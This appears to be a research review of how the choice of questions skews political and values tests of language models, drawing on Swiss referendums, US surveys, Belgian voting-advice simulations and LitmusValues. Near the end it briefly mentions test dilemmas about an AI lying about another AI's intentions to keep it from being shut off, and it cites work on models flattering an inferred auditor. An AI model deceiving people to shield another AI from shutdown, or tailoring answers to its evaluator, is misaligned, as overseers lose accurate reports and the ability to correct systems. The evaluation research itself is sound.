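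One possible target is the model's average behaviour over the questions its users ask. A researcher with this target should count common questions more heavily than rare ones. Whether freer markets make freer people would then count for little, because few users have probably asked a chatbot that. Aldahoul and colleagues came closer to this target than a questionnaire does. They took the users' questions from 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT and put them to newer models. The sample is still imperfect, because all the conversations were with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and people may ask today's models different questions.

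A researcher may instead want to estimate a model's position relative to a human population, such as voters or members of a parliament. This requires questions that matter in that population's politics and people's answers to them, even if users never ask a chatbot those questions. The comparison also depends on what Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence, meaning that an attribute such as "values" is the same thing in a model as in a person. A voter who wants a higher minimum wage will often want other protections for workers too, but researchers can't assume that a model's answers correlate in the same way.

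The remaining target is how a model behaves in consequential decisions, such as when an official asks it which of two policies to adopt. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its votes on specific proposals, which are closer to such decisions. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice site that asks candidates 75 policy questions. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of Switzerland's lower house. Flagship models from nine companies then read official summaries of 48 recent national referendums and had to vote yes or no on each. One model refused almost every time, which left eight for the comparison.

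On the questionnaire, these models agreed most with left-wing parties, and slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the Centre party (by 4 percentage points). On the referendums, they agreed more with the Centre party than with the Social Democrats (by 22 points). A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it favoured in the referendums (the correlation was −0.25, which with eight models is indistinguishable from zero).

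This is suggestive, but the two tests differ in more than how concrete their questions are. The questionnaire had four answer options and the referendums had two. The questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against, whereas the main referendum prompts contained only a summary. Grok voted no on 94 per cent of the referendums and Mistral on 83 per cent, at similar rates whether yes was the progressive or the conservative choice. Models may also have answered from memory of the results. The prompts gave each vote's title and date, and GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 47 of 48 referendums. A model that relied on memory would probably look centrist, because parties in the centre tend to be on the winning side. The models' votes also had no consequences, so even this experiment recorded only what models say about decisions, rather than what they do when making them.

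The choice of target can change the estimate a great deal. If users ask about health nine times as often as about policing, Model A gives them the left-wing answer 84 per cent of the time. The figure is 60 per cent for a researcher who gives the two topics equal weight, and 30 per cent for a police department that consults the model about policing. All three figures are correct, but a test designed for one of these purposes could be badly wrong for the others.

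Some researchers are interested only in the particular votes or questions they study. Clinton notes that the selection of votes may not matter to someone who studies why legislators vote as they do on the issues that come up. Likewise, a developer who wants to know whether an update changed a model's answers to the 62 Political Compass propositions can compare its answers before and after the update.

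### The view that the questions define the concept

One could go further and define a concept entirely by the test that measures it, a view philosophers of science call operationalism. A model's "economic position" would then mean its score on the economic items. Different items would define a different concept, so the choice of items couldn't bias anything.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) defends a related but milder view. It argues that instruments help to create what they measure and that a prompt is an intervention, not a neutral observation. In one of its examples, LaMDA, an early Google model, answered questions about family differently when only phrases such as "important" and "not important" changed. If the model had no settled answer beforehand, it is misleading to say that one wording reveals its answer and another distorts it.

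The strict view is coherent, but it rules out most of what people want to do with scores. Someone who holds it can report GPT-4o's score on the Political Compass's economic axis but can't conclude that GPT-4o is left-wing, because that word covers many questions the test doesn't contain. They also have no reason to average the Political Compass with another quiz, since the two would measure different things. People care about these scores because of what models might tell users in other conversations, so they are already making claims about questions outside the test.

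The problem also remains under Johnson's milder view, because the choice of instrument matters more if the instrument partly creates the result. Johnson therefore wants evaluators to report distributions of answers instead of single verdicts and to state their assumptions.

### Whether a model has a disposition to estimate

A more serious objection is that a model has no single position for a test to get wrong. Research on legislatures assumes that each member has an ideal point, but Aldahoul and colleagues deny that a model has a "single latent ideology" of this kind. They asked models to answer as a voter, a member of Congress or a Supreme Court justice, and they define a model's ideology as the pattern of positions it expresses when prompted in a particular role. A model then has many distributions of answers, one for each combination of role, instructions and settings.

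They give a reason to expect people and models to differ here. People are under some pressure to be coherent, because contradictions are uncomfortable, party loyalties tie opinions together and inconsistency can damage a reputation. Models face none of these pressures, though training may teach them to sound consistent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further, arguing that researchers should evaluate a model as a diverse population instead of an individual. It treats the values a model expresses as a joint result of its trained weights, the context and the course of its reasoning.

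The evidence is mixed on how much a model's answers depend on the situation. When Aldahoul and colleagues dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, the answers of 33 models still agreed fairly well with the originals. The average kappa was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was no worse than when they kept the role and changed a verb.

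Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead of the role. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving a sum of money or saving a hundred animals. They did so while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The researchers used the choices to rank 50 outcomes in each context. About 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, even though the rankings from two contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, which by itself looks like strong evidence for stable preferences. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another.

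The high correlation is less reassuring than it seems, because the list includes items such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which almost any respondent would rank far apart in any context. Political tests consist mostly of contested questions, and Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that context matters more for these. In a related experiment, they asked models to compare countries on traits such as culture and beauty. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task altered the pattern of choices significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons, while changing the wording did so in 10 per cent. Asking with no task produced some of the most unusual rankings, so it didn't provide a neutral baseline. This is a problem for questionnaires, which usually ask this way.

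A more radical possibility is that the answers have little to do with what the questions say. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. Their method relies on pairs of items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent should agree with one and disagree with the other, whereas a respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both. If *θ* is the trait, *b* the tendency to agree and *m* the midpoint of the scale, the average answers are

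- items where agreement indicates the trait: *θ* + *b*
- items where agreement indicates its opposite: 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The correlation between respondents' average scores on the two kinds of item will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in the tendency to agree. Across five personality traits, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for about 21,000 people, and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models to the tendency to agree.

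Someone can therefore produce almost any profile by choosing items. For example, if a model has *θ* = 3 and *b* = 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, its anxiety score is 3.5 on a test made only of "I worry" items and 2.5 on a test made only of "I keep my cool" items, which are scored in reverse.

It isn't clear how far this extends to political tests of leading models. Meyer and colleagues didn't study political values, and 46 of their 56 models were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. On average, the ten proprietary models had about half as much of this bias as the open ones, though still more than people. The study's percentages also describe differences between models, and a leaning that every model shares would add nothing to those differences. The result is therefore a stronger reason to distrust rankings of models than to doubt that most of them lean left.

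*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) offers two criteria that make the objection easier to test. A model is reliable on a statement if it takes the same side however the researcher words the prompt. It is consistent if it takes the same side on related statements within an issue, or leans the same way across issues. In the paper's terms, a model that is only reliable has a political bias, meaning preferences on particular policies, while one that is also consistent has a political worldview.

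One study tested six models on 239 statements from voting advice sites in seven European countries. It also used paraphrases of each statement, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning, reversed the order of the answer options, and took 30 answers to each prompt. A statement counted as reliable only if the model kept the same position throughout, which meant switching its answer when the meaning was reversed. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, had little trouble with paraphrases, about the same as six students, but much more with negation. On the reliable statements, the mid-sized and large models were left-wing on the environment, welfare and social liberalism. Most of them were right-wing on law and order, and they took no clear side on migration. These models are now very old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

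The criteria are still useful because they show when the argument about votes is strongest. If a model isn't reliable, its score depends heavily on wording, and the choice of topics may matter little. If it is reliable and leans the same way on every issue, almost any selection of topics will give the same result. The selection matters most when a model answers each question reliably but leans different ways on different issues, which is roughly what Ceron and colleagues found in the larger models.

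Their method can cause an agenda effect of its own, because dropping the statements on which a model is unreliable means that each model is scored on a different set of statements. Flan-T5 had too few reliable statements on migration and on law and order to be informative on those issues, so its overall score came mostly from others. A similar problem arises with legislators who miss certain kinds of votes.

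### What bias means without a single disposition

Even if the objection is right, a score can still be biased. Let *a*(*q*, *c*) be the probability that a model gives the left-wing answer to question *q* in context *c*, where the context includes the role, the task and the wording. A researcher can choose weights *w*(*q*, *c*) that add up to one and define the target as

*T* = Σ *w*(*q*, *c*) × *a*(*q*, *c*)

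For average behaviour towards users, the weights would be how often users ask each question in each context. The test's score is an average of the same probabilities over the test's own questions and contexts, and the bias is the expected difference between this score and *T*. This definition doesn't require the model to have an inner ideology, or even to be consistent.

The drawback is that each reasonable set of weights gives the model a different position, so nobody can say whether a score is biased until the researcher states the weights.

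Articles about "political bias" usually use "bias" to mean a departure from neutrality, which is not the meaning here. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid that usage because political neutrality has no clear definition. An agenda effect can be identified without defining a neutral point. For example, a test that makes a very left-wing model look moderate is biased, while one that correctly shows the model to be very left-wing is not.

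### Whether the omitted questions matter

The second premise, that tests are unrepresentative, is easy to accept for a fixed list of questions such as the Political Compass. Convenience can also affect which questions are included. Barmettler left out eight Smartvote budget questions because their format didn't suit the statistical method, and acknowledges that left and right often differ most sharply on such questions.

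Ainsley and colleagues say that the usefulness of recorded votes depends on the population they are intended to represent. Likewise, a test of an AI model can be representative of one set of questions and not of another. Barmettler's 48 referendums include all but two of the federal votes that Switzerland held in five years, but they are surely a poor sample of what people ask chatbots.

The third premise is harder to establish, and it can be true of one model and false of another. With many topics, the agenda effect is

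Σ (*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ\*) × *a*ₜ

where *w*ₜ is topic *t*'s share of the test, *w*ₜ\* its share of the target population and *a*ₜ the model's percentage of left-wing answers on it. The errors can cancel. Suppose a test gives health ten percentage points too much space and policing ten too little, which raises Model A's score by 6 points. If it also gives ten points too much to a topic on which the model is 30 per cent left-wing, at the expense of one on which it is 90 per cent left-wing, the score comes out right. The effect is large only when the topics with too much space are mostly ones on which the model leans further to one side than it does on the rest.

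An unbalanced list of topics is therefore a reason to check a test, but doesn't prove that its score is wrong. The findings on law and order and on Mistral Large show gaps between topics. To work out how much those gaps distort a particular score, a researcher also needs to know each topic's share of the test and of the target.

Scoring a test by adding or averaging the answers doesn't correct for the choice of questions. Barmettler used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of questions on which members' answers vary most. This gives more weight to questions that divide the Swiss parliament. That is sensible for comparing models with its members, but it doesn't match the mix of questions that users ask. The item response models of the previous section can allow for cutpoints that lie close together, but they can't supply answers on a missing topic. Reweighting the answers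 to match the target population can help, provided the test has at least some items on every important topic.

### Who sets the agenda

In a legislature, some members help choose the votes that reveal their own positions, and they often know roughly how their colleagues will vote. The person who writes a values test chooses the questions, and the model has no influence over them. This makes values tests more like interest group ratings than like the full record of a legislature.

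An interest group announces which side of each vote it considers correct, then rates each legislator by the percentage of her votes that match (Poole 1981). A values test with a preset answer key is scored in nearly the same way, so its scores may be prone to the artificial extremism that Snyder found in ratings. Researchers usually lack the motives that Brunell and colleagues attribute to the groups, but they can still pick an unbalanced set of items by accident.

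A model can affect its own score by refusing to answer. Poole notes that some interest groups counted an absence as an incorrect vote, and he removed absences to make the ratings comparable. Barmettler instead scored unusable questionnaire answers as the neutral midpoint when calculating positions. Either choice affects the score, and a model that refuses mostly on certain topics changes the mix of topics on which it is judged.

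Legislators' votes also have an advantage over questionnaire answers because they are actions with consequences. A vote helps decide whether a bill passes, and constituents and party leaders may hold the member to account for it. A model's answer to a test item is at best a sign of what the model would do elsewhere.

The most important difference from studying votes is that researchers can ask an AI model the questions that are missing. Ainsley and colleagues had to rely on simulations to study the effect of unrecorded votes. A researcher who suspects that a test has too few questions about policing can write thirty more and put them to the model the same day. Trhlik and colleagues showed that this is feasible on a large scale by collecting more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The researcher still has to think of the missing questions and ask them while the same version of the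 model is available.

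## Studies that change the set of questions

### Half a million versions of one questionnaire

The cleanest measurement of an agenda effect comes from human respondents, because researchers can hold people's answers fixed and change only which ones count. Before Belgium's 2007 election, political scientists from four universities drew up a voting advice questionnaire for the Flemish public broadcaster. They wrote 50 statements, such as "high pensions should be taxed more", and kept 36. The parties and a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians had answered all 50. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) used these answers to calculate what advice people would have received from a different 36 statements.

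The researchers drew 500,000 sets at random from about 937 billion possible ones. For each set, they calculated how closely every person agreed with every party and treated the closest party as that person's voting advice. Each set thus produced a share of people matched with each party, similar to an election result.

| Party or alliance | Average share of advice (%) | Standard deviation | Share of the 2007 vote (%) |
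|---|---|---|---|
| Groen! (greens) | 3.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| SP.A-Spirit (socialists) | 39.2 | 7.2 | 16.3 |
| CD&V-N-VA (Christian democrats) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 29.6 |
| VLD-Vivant (liberals) | 6.8 | 3.9 | 18.8 |
| Vlaams Belang (extreme right) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 19.0 |

Across half a million draws of questions, the Christian democrats' share of the advice ranged from 5 to 32 per cent, the liberals' from 0.3 to 23 and Vlaams Belang's from 4 to 26. The selection of questions explains all of this variation, since nothing else changed. However, these ranges include the most extreme draws. With a standard deviation of 4.1, about 95 per cent of the sets would give the Christian democrats between 8 and 24 per cent, still a threefold difference.

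The simulation counts only the closest party, so someone who agrees with one party on 25 statements and with another on 24 can get different advice when a couple of statements change. An average score would change less. But any two sets of statements in the simulation share about 26 on average, which reduces the variation in results because the sets are much more alike than two questionnaires by different authors. For a simple average, drawing 36 items from a pool of 50 gives a standard deviation √(14/49), or about 0.53, times what it would be with a very large pool of equally varied items. The spread between independently written tests could well be twice as large.

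Many voting advice sites give some statements more weight than others. When Walgrave and colleagues weighted each statement by how much space a party's manifesto gave to the issue, the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5, as one would expect when a few heavily weighted statements decide much of the result.

On average, the table shows the socialists as the best match for 39 per cent of people, but they won 16 per cent of the vote. Some of that gap must come from voters who choose a party for reasons other than its policies, so the vote share isn't the correct value for the advice to match. But if the pool of 50 statements did favour the socialists, nearly all the sets drawn from it would too. The 36 statements the broadcaster used gave results close to the simulated averages.

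The choice of statements can also shift results in a predictable direction. *A perfect match?* (2014) examined a Belgian voting advice questionnaire and found that including more left–right statements matched left-wing voters with left-wing parties, and right-wing voters with right-wing parties, more often. It also favoured parties with more extreme positions. Parties did worse when the questionnaire contained more statements about salient issues.

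### The same models beside legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues made the widest comparison of question sets for AI models. They gave 43 models three kinds of question and placed the models on the same scales as people who had faced those questions.

| | Bills | Court cases | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,221 votes in Congress since 2007 | 1,749 Supreme Court cases, 2006–2026 | 46 policy questions from a large election survey |
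| Role given to the model | Member of the House | Supreme Court judge | Voter |
| Answers offered | Yay, nay, abstain | Side A, side B, neither | Usually support or oppose |
| People compared | 1,327 legislators | 16 justices | 60,000 respondents |
| Scaling method | A version of NOMINATE, two dimensions | Item response model, one dimension | Principal component analysis |

On the bills, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties on the main left–right dimension. They looked more liberal on a second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights. On the court cases, every model scored to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. But most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by either party, partly because so many cases are decided almost unanimously.

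The survey gave a much clearer result, with every model on the Democratic side. On its scale, self-described strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The most liberal models, including GPT-4o, were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and the most conservative were close to the average weak Democrat.

The choice of questions may not explain why models look moderate on bills and liberal on survey questions. The studies also differ in every row of the table, and the difference in reference group alone could account for much of the contrast.

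Aldahoul and colleagues coded each survey answer as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers, which is 1 − *m*², where *m* is the average answer. The models' mean variance was 0.60, which corresponds to giving the liberal answer about 82 per cent of the time. Strong partisans among the voters had almost the same variance, 0.61. Members of Congress voted far more uniformly. When the researchers coded each vote by whether a member sided with the majority of their party, the median variance was 0.19, which corresponds to siding with the party about 95 per cent of the time.

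A respondent who gives the liberal answer 82 per cent of the time is thus a typical strong Democrat among voters but would be an unusually moderate Democrat in Congress. The calculation is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it shows that the contrast could arise even if models answered bills and survey questions the same way.

Guesswork may explain part of the court result. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text of a bill or a case rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one. When they coded answers on the cases by which party's appointees the model sided with, the median model's variance was 0.99, which means a split of about 55 to 45. A model that can't identify the conservative side will score near the middle, just as a respondent who answers the Political Compass at random does. Guesswork is a weaker explanation for the bills, where the variance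 was 0.66, or a split of about 79 to 21.

Neither explanation easily accounts for changes in the order of the models. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative on bills and among the most liberal on the survey. Phi 3.5 MoE, from Microsoft, was the reverse. A new reference group shifts all the models' scores together, so something else must have separated these two, such as the questions, the assigned role or noise. Dropping the instruction to act as a voter changed most models' answers only modestly, but that check covered the survey questions, not the bills. Noise is a serious possibility for models at the extremes. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was among the most liberal on both bills and cases, and was the only model whose answers often changed when the researchers shuffled the options.

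Comparing topics within the survey gives better evidence on question selection, because the role, the reference group and the answer format stay essentially the same. On the scale Aldahoul and colleagues used, the average strong Democrat is at 0, the average strong Republican is at 1 and the median voter is near 0.30. About half of the combinations of model and issue fell below 0, and only about 3 per cent fell above 1.

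A large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but most were between the two groups of partisans on gun control, immigration and taxes. A test limited to the first four topics would therefore make models look further left than a test limited to the other three.

The choice of topic also changes which model looks most conservative. Among the eight models plotted, Claude looked most conservative on abortion, Gemini on climate, and Calme, a small open model, on policing. These rankings are probably unreliable, since the 46 questions cover eight issues, an average of fewer than six each.

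A new set of questions from the same source made less difference. Aldahoul and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned open models the survey's 2022 and 2024 questions, and all three came out near the average strong Democrat both times. The same survey team chose both sets, which probably overlap, so this result would be expected if the topics covered matter more than the particular questions.

Their conversation data adds a fourth set of questions, written by ChatGPT users. A panel of three judge models labelled each free-text reply as liberal, conservative or neutral, and most were neutral. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 23.5 (Mistral Large 3). So the models still lean liberal when the questions come from users instead of surveys, but the size of the lean can't be compared with the survey results, because the judges rated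 the slant of whole replies and agreed with one another only moderately.

Grok's result shows how much one odd topic can affect an estimate. The sample included 66 prompts about alternate histories involving Nazi Germany, and the panel labelled 59 per cent of Grok's replies to them (about 39) conservative. Grok had roughly 118 conservative replies in total, so about a third came from this topic. If users had sent fewer of these prompts, Grok would have seemed more liberal, with no change in the model.

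### Questionnaires and votes on real proposals

Barmettler found a larger shift than any of these when he compared eight flagship models' answers to the 75-question Smartvote questionnaire with their answers on 48 Swiss referendums. For each model, he correlated the six main parties' left–right positions with how much the model agreed with each party. A negative correlation means that the model agrees less with parties further to the right. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums.

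Agreement peaked in the middle, so the positive number doesn't mean that the models sided with the far right. For five of the eight models, agreement was highest with the Centre party. The change came mostly from the left, where agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and 33 with the Greens, compared with only 6 for the centre-right FDP. The *p*-value for the change in correlations was 0.008, the smallest the test can give with eight models, and it requires all eight to have moved in the same direction.

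That common shift is much stronger evidence than the correlation of −0.25 between models' positions on the two tests. The correlation rests on only eight models, and they barely differ on the questionnaire. Pairs of flagship models agreed 92 per cent of the time by Barmettler's measure, compared with 89 per cent for pairs of politicians from the same party. When respondents are this similar on one test, their small differences are unlikely to predict much about their positions on another, even if both tests measure the same thing well.

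Selection can't claim the whole shift, because the answer options, the scoring and the supporting text changed too. The benchmark also moved from individual politicians' answers to official party recommendations. Barmettler argues that the move from four answer options to two lowers agreement but can't reverse the ordering of the parties. In principle it can. His questionnaire score counts "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and penalises the square of the difference. Suppose that a model and two parties answer three questions as follows:

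| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Four-option agreement | Yes–no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Rather yes | Rather yes | | |
| Party A | Yes | Rather no | Rather no | 83% | 33% |
| Party B | No | Rather yes | Rather yes | 67% | 67% |

The model is closer to Party A on the first measure and to Party B on the second. The example is contrived, and scoring alone seems unlikely to have produced a fall of 37 points on the left and 6 on the centre-right. Rescoring the questionnaire answers as yes or no would show whether it did.

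The supporting text probably matters less. Giving the models the full official booklet, with arguments from both sides, left 81 to 96 per cent of their answers unchanged. It is harder to rule out that the models remembered the results. Barmettler compared referendums from before and after each model's release and found no significant difference in how often the models matched the outcome, but he reports figures for only two models, each with only eight votes after its release.

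Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the questionnaire covers principles, whereas a referendum concerns a particular bill with costs. A cautious model might endorse the principle and reject the bill. Since left-wing parties more often recommend change, a model that rejects change will seem to move right.

This would be an agenda effect, because its direction depends on who brought the proposals. By Barmettler's count, a yes vote was the progressive choice in 23 of the referendums and the conservative choice in 17. A model that always votes no agrees with a consistently progressive party on 17 of these 40 (42.5 per cent) and with a consistently conservative party on 23 (57.5 per cent), so it looks right-leaning by 15 points. If conservatives had brought 23 of the proposals and progressives 17, the same model would look left-leaning by 15 points.

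The account fits Grok and Mistral, which voted no on most referendums whatever their political direction. It doesn't fit the other six models nearly as well, since none of them departed significantly from voting yes half the time. Their shift needs another explanation, and the particular mix of issues on the ballot is a plausible one. Even within the questionnaire, the 66 models were significantly left of the Swiss parliament in nine of 13 policy categories but not in the other four: security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and media. (With about five questions per category, some of those four may simply have had too few to show a lean.)

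An experiment could separate these causes by giving the models the referendum proposals in the questionnaire's format, with four answers and the same scoring, and the questionnaire's proposals in the referendum format. Until someone does this, we can say that a left-wing result on Smartvote doesn't guarantee one on Swiss referendums, but we don't know whether the choice of questions is the reason.

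Models can look left-leaning rather than centrist even when they vote on real proposals. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026), models voted for or against 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. In all three countries, they agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-conservative and far-right ones.

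Chen and colleagues observe that this matches what Ceron and colleagues found with voting advice questionnaires. The match is only in general direction, because the studies used different sets of models and covered different countries. It doesn't test whether a model's questionnaire score predicts its votes, and it doesn't refute Barmettler. Most of the models in the parliamentary study were small open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, alongside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, while Barmettler tested flagships from 2025 and 2026. The parliamentary study also gave its models only the part of each motion that demands action, without the reasoning, so the motions may have resembled questionnaire statements more than bills with a price attached.

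The main attraction of this approach is its coverage. Chen and colleagues criticise questionnaires for relying on a few dozen statements that experts picked, and they try to avoid this by using all the motions from a given period. Researchers then no longer choose the individual questions, but the parliament still decides which issues the motions cover.

It also leaves results open to the reverse of Grok's problem. Suppose a left-wing party supports 70 per cent of motions and a right-wing party supports 45 per cent. A model that votes for everything will agree with the left-wing party more often and look left-wing, whatever the motions contain. How much this affected the results depends on how often each model and party voted in favour. The Spanish results give some reason to suspect that it had an effect. On a two-dimensional map of economic and cultural positions, the models fell almost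 exactly on a diagonal line, which could happen if they differed mainly in one thing, such as their readiness to vote yes.

The map can also make AI models look more moderate than their votes suggest. To build it, Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts experts' ratings of each party from its votes, then applied it to the AI models. In the Netherlands, the AI models got cultural scores of about 5 to 6, while the progressive parties scored between 1 and 2. Erratic votes tend to pull the predicted scores towards the average party, so a central position could reflect moderation or inconsistency. The ranking of parties by their agreement with the AI models is probably more reliable evidence here than the map coordinates.

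### Changing the questions and keeping the method

A few studies come closer to the Belgian simulation by asking the same models different sets of questions with the same prompts and scoring. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the Political Compass with political items from the World Values Survey. They gave 11 models 89 statements, each in 30 versions that combined different wordings of the statement with different openings, and collected three answers to each version. A classifier then sorted the mostly free-text answers into agreement, disagreement, neutrality or irrelevance.

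For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. The score is half the difference between the two results:

score = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A model that agrees with every statement has a net agreement of 1 on both sides, so it scores zero however many statements of each kind the test contains.

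This safeguard is useful with the Political Compass, whose propositions are unevenly split between right and left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) classified 36 of the 62 propositions as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as neither. They scored answers from −2 to 2 and averaged them with equal weights, so a model that mildly agreed with every proposition would score about 0.26 points to the right of centre. The website uses different weights, so this figure doesn't apply to its coordinates. Models still came out on the left in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, so the imbalance can't explain the usual left-leaning result and may have hidden some of it.

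Faulborn and colleagues found that, even with the safeguard, the Political Compass put GPT-3.5 noticeably further left than the World Values Survey items did. It also exaggerated the cultural lean of the Mistral models. GPT-4 was near the centre on both sets of statements, and neither put any model clearly on the right.

The rankings agreed only moderately. Kendall's τ, which compares how two lists order every possible pair, was 0.71 for economic issues and 0.6 for cultural ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so the two instruments put about 8 pairs in opposite orders on economics and 11 on culture. Either instrument can be used to tell whether these models lean left, but switching instruments changes which of two models ranks further left about one time in six.

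GPT-3.5's answers on welfare show how this happens. It agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support", which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues attribute the difference to framing, but the first statement concerns only people who refuse work, and plenty of voters would endorse both. On this reading, GPT-3.5 has a consistent view that looks right-wing or left-wing depending on which part of it a test covers.

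The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of changing the issues and changing the phrasing. The mix of items behind each score may also have shifted, because the researchers discarded about a third of the answers for low classifier confidence. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the disagreement about rankings might be larger or smaller for current models.

Selecting questions from a single pool avoids most of these complications. In the first stage of their study, before they varied who appeared to be asking, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers or to Republicans'. They measured closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that would turn one set of answers into the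 other. On a yes–no question, this is the difference between the percentages who say yes.

The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of all 1,540 questions. This rose to 70 to 77 per cent on the 500 questions that divided the two parties most, and to 75 to 82 per cent on the 293 most divisive. The prompt, answer options and comparison groups stayed the same, so the rise of nearly 20 points comes from the selection of questions.

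Because each of these sets contains the next, one can also work out roughly what happened on the questions in between. Taking the middle of each range gives:

| Questions, by size of the gap between the parties | Number | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gaps | 293 | about 79% |
| Next largest | 207 | about 66% |
| All the rest | 1,040 | about 54% |

On two thirds of the questions, then, the models were only slightly more likely to be closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

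The scoring could produce this result even if models are no more left-wing on divisive issues. If 52 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes is at a distance of 0.48 from the Democrats and 0.50 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats even though the difference is trivial. If 80 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans say yes, the distances are 0.2 and 0.7, and the same answer is much more informative. The score counts both questions equally. When the parties hardly differ, small quirks in a model's answers determine which party it is closer to, and this moves the percentage towards 50.

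The 293 most divisive questions are therefore useful for finding out which party a model resembles when the parties disagree. But they give a poor estimate of how often a typical Republican would find the model's answers foreign, because Republicans and Democrats answered most of the 1,540 questions fairly similarly.

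## Questions chosen because they divide models or values

Models looked more consistently Democratic on Törnberg and Schimmel's most divisive survey questions than on the full set. Many newer values tests contain only divisive questions, chosen because they pose dilemmas that are hard to settle or because different models answer them differently.

### Why test writers want hard questions

A question that every model answers the same way can't help to rank them. *Adaptive* tests, which choose each question in the light of earlier answers, make this precise. *Raising the Bar* (2024) describes a test of how well models conform to human values, and draws on a standard formula for how much an item adds to the estimate of a model's position:

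information = *c*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the item's discrimination and *p* is the probability that the model gives the conforming answer. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so one balanced question gives about as much information as 25 lopsided ones with the same discrimination.

Hard questions also help researchers learn a model's priorities. Almost any model will endorse honesty and kindness when asked about each separately. To learn which one the model puts first, a researcher needs a situation where the two conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 1,440 answers to such conflicts from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside a conventional 40-item questionnaire.

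These are good reasons, but leaving out the easy questions changes the result. Suppose that in 95 per cent of the situations where a lie would help someone, the choice is easy and Models C and D always tell the truth. In the hardest 5 per cent, Model C tells the truth 60 per cent of the time and Model D 20 per cent. Overall, C is truthful 98 per cent of the time and D 96 per cent. On a test made only of hard cases, the gap is 40 points instead of 2, and Model D seems to put kindness ahead of honesty, although it lies in only 4 per cent of all situations.

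This is the artificial extremism Snyder described, with dilemmas in place of votes. The 40-point difference between C and D is real, and a developer may care only about the hard cases if lives are at stake in them. But that difference doesn't describe how the models usually behave.

### LitmusValues and its dilemmas

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, built LitmusValues, a test that ranks a model's values by its choices when those values conflict. They hoped the ranking would give early warning of dangerous behaviour.

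Chiu and colleagues condensed the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models into 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. They then took 1,040 simple questions about risky AI behaviour, for example whether a model would lie about another AI's intentions to keep that AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten short dilemmas in settings such as hospitals and schools. The researchers instructed it to write dilemmas that are "difficult to decide and have no definite answer". They drew 3,000 at random from the more than 10,000 results and named the set AIRiskDilemmas. The random draw makes the 3,000 representative of the generated pool, but the pool leaves out easy cases by design.

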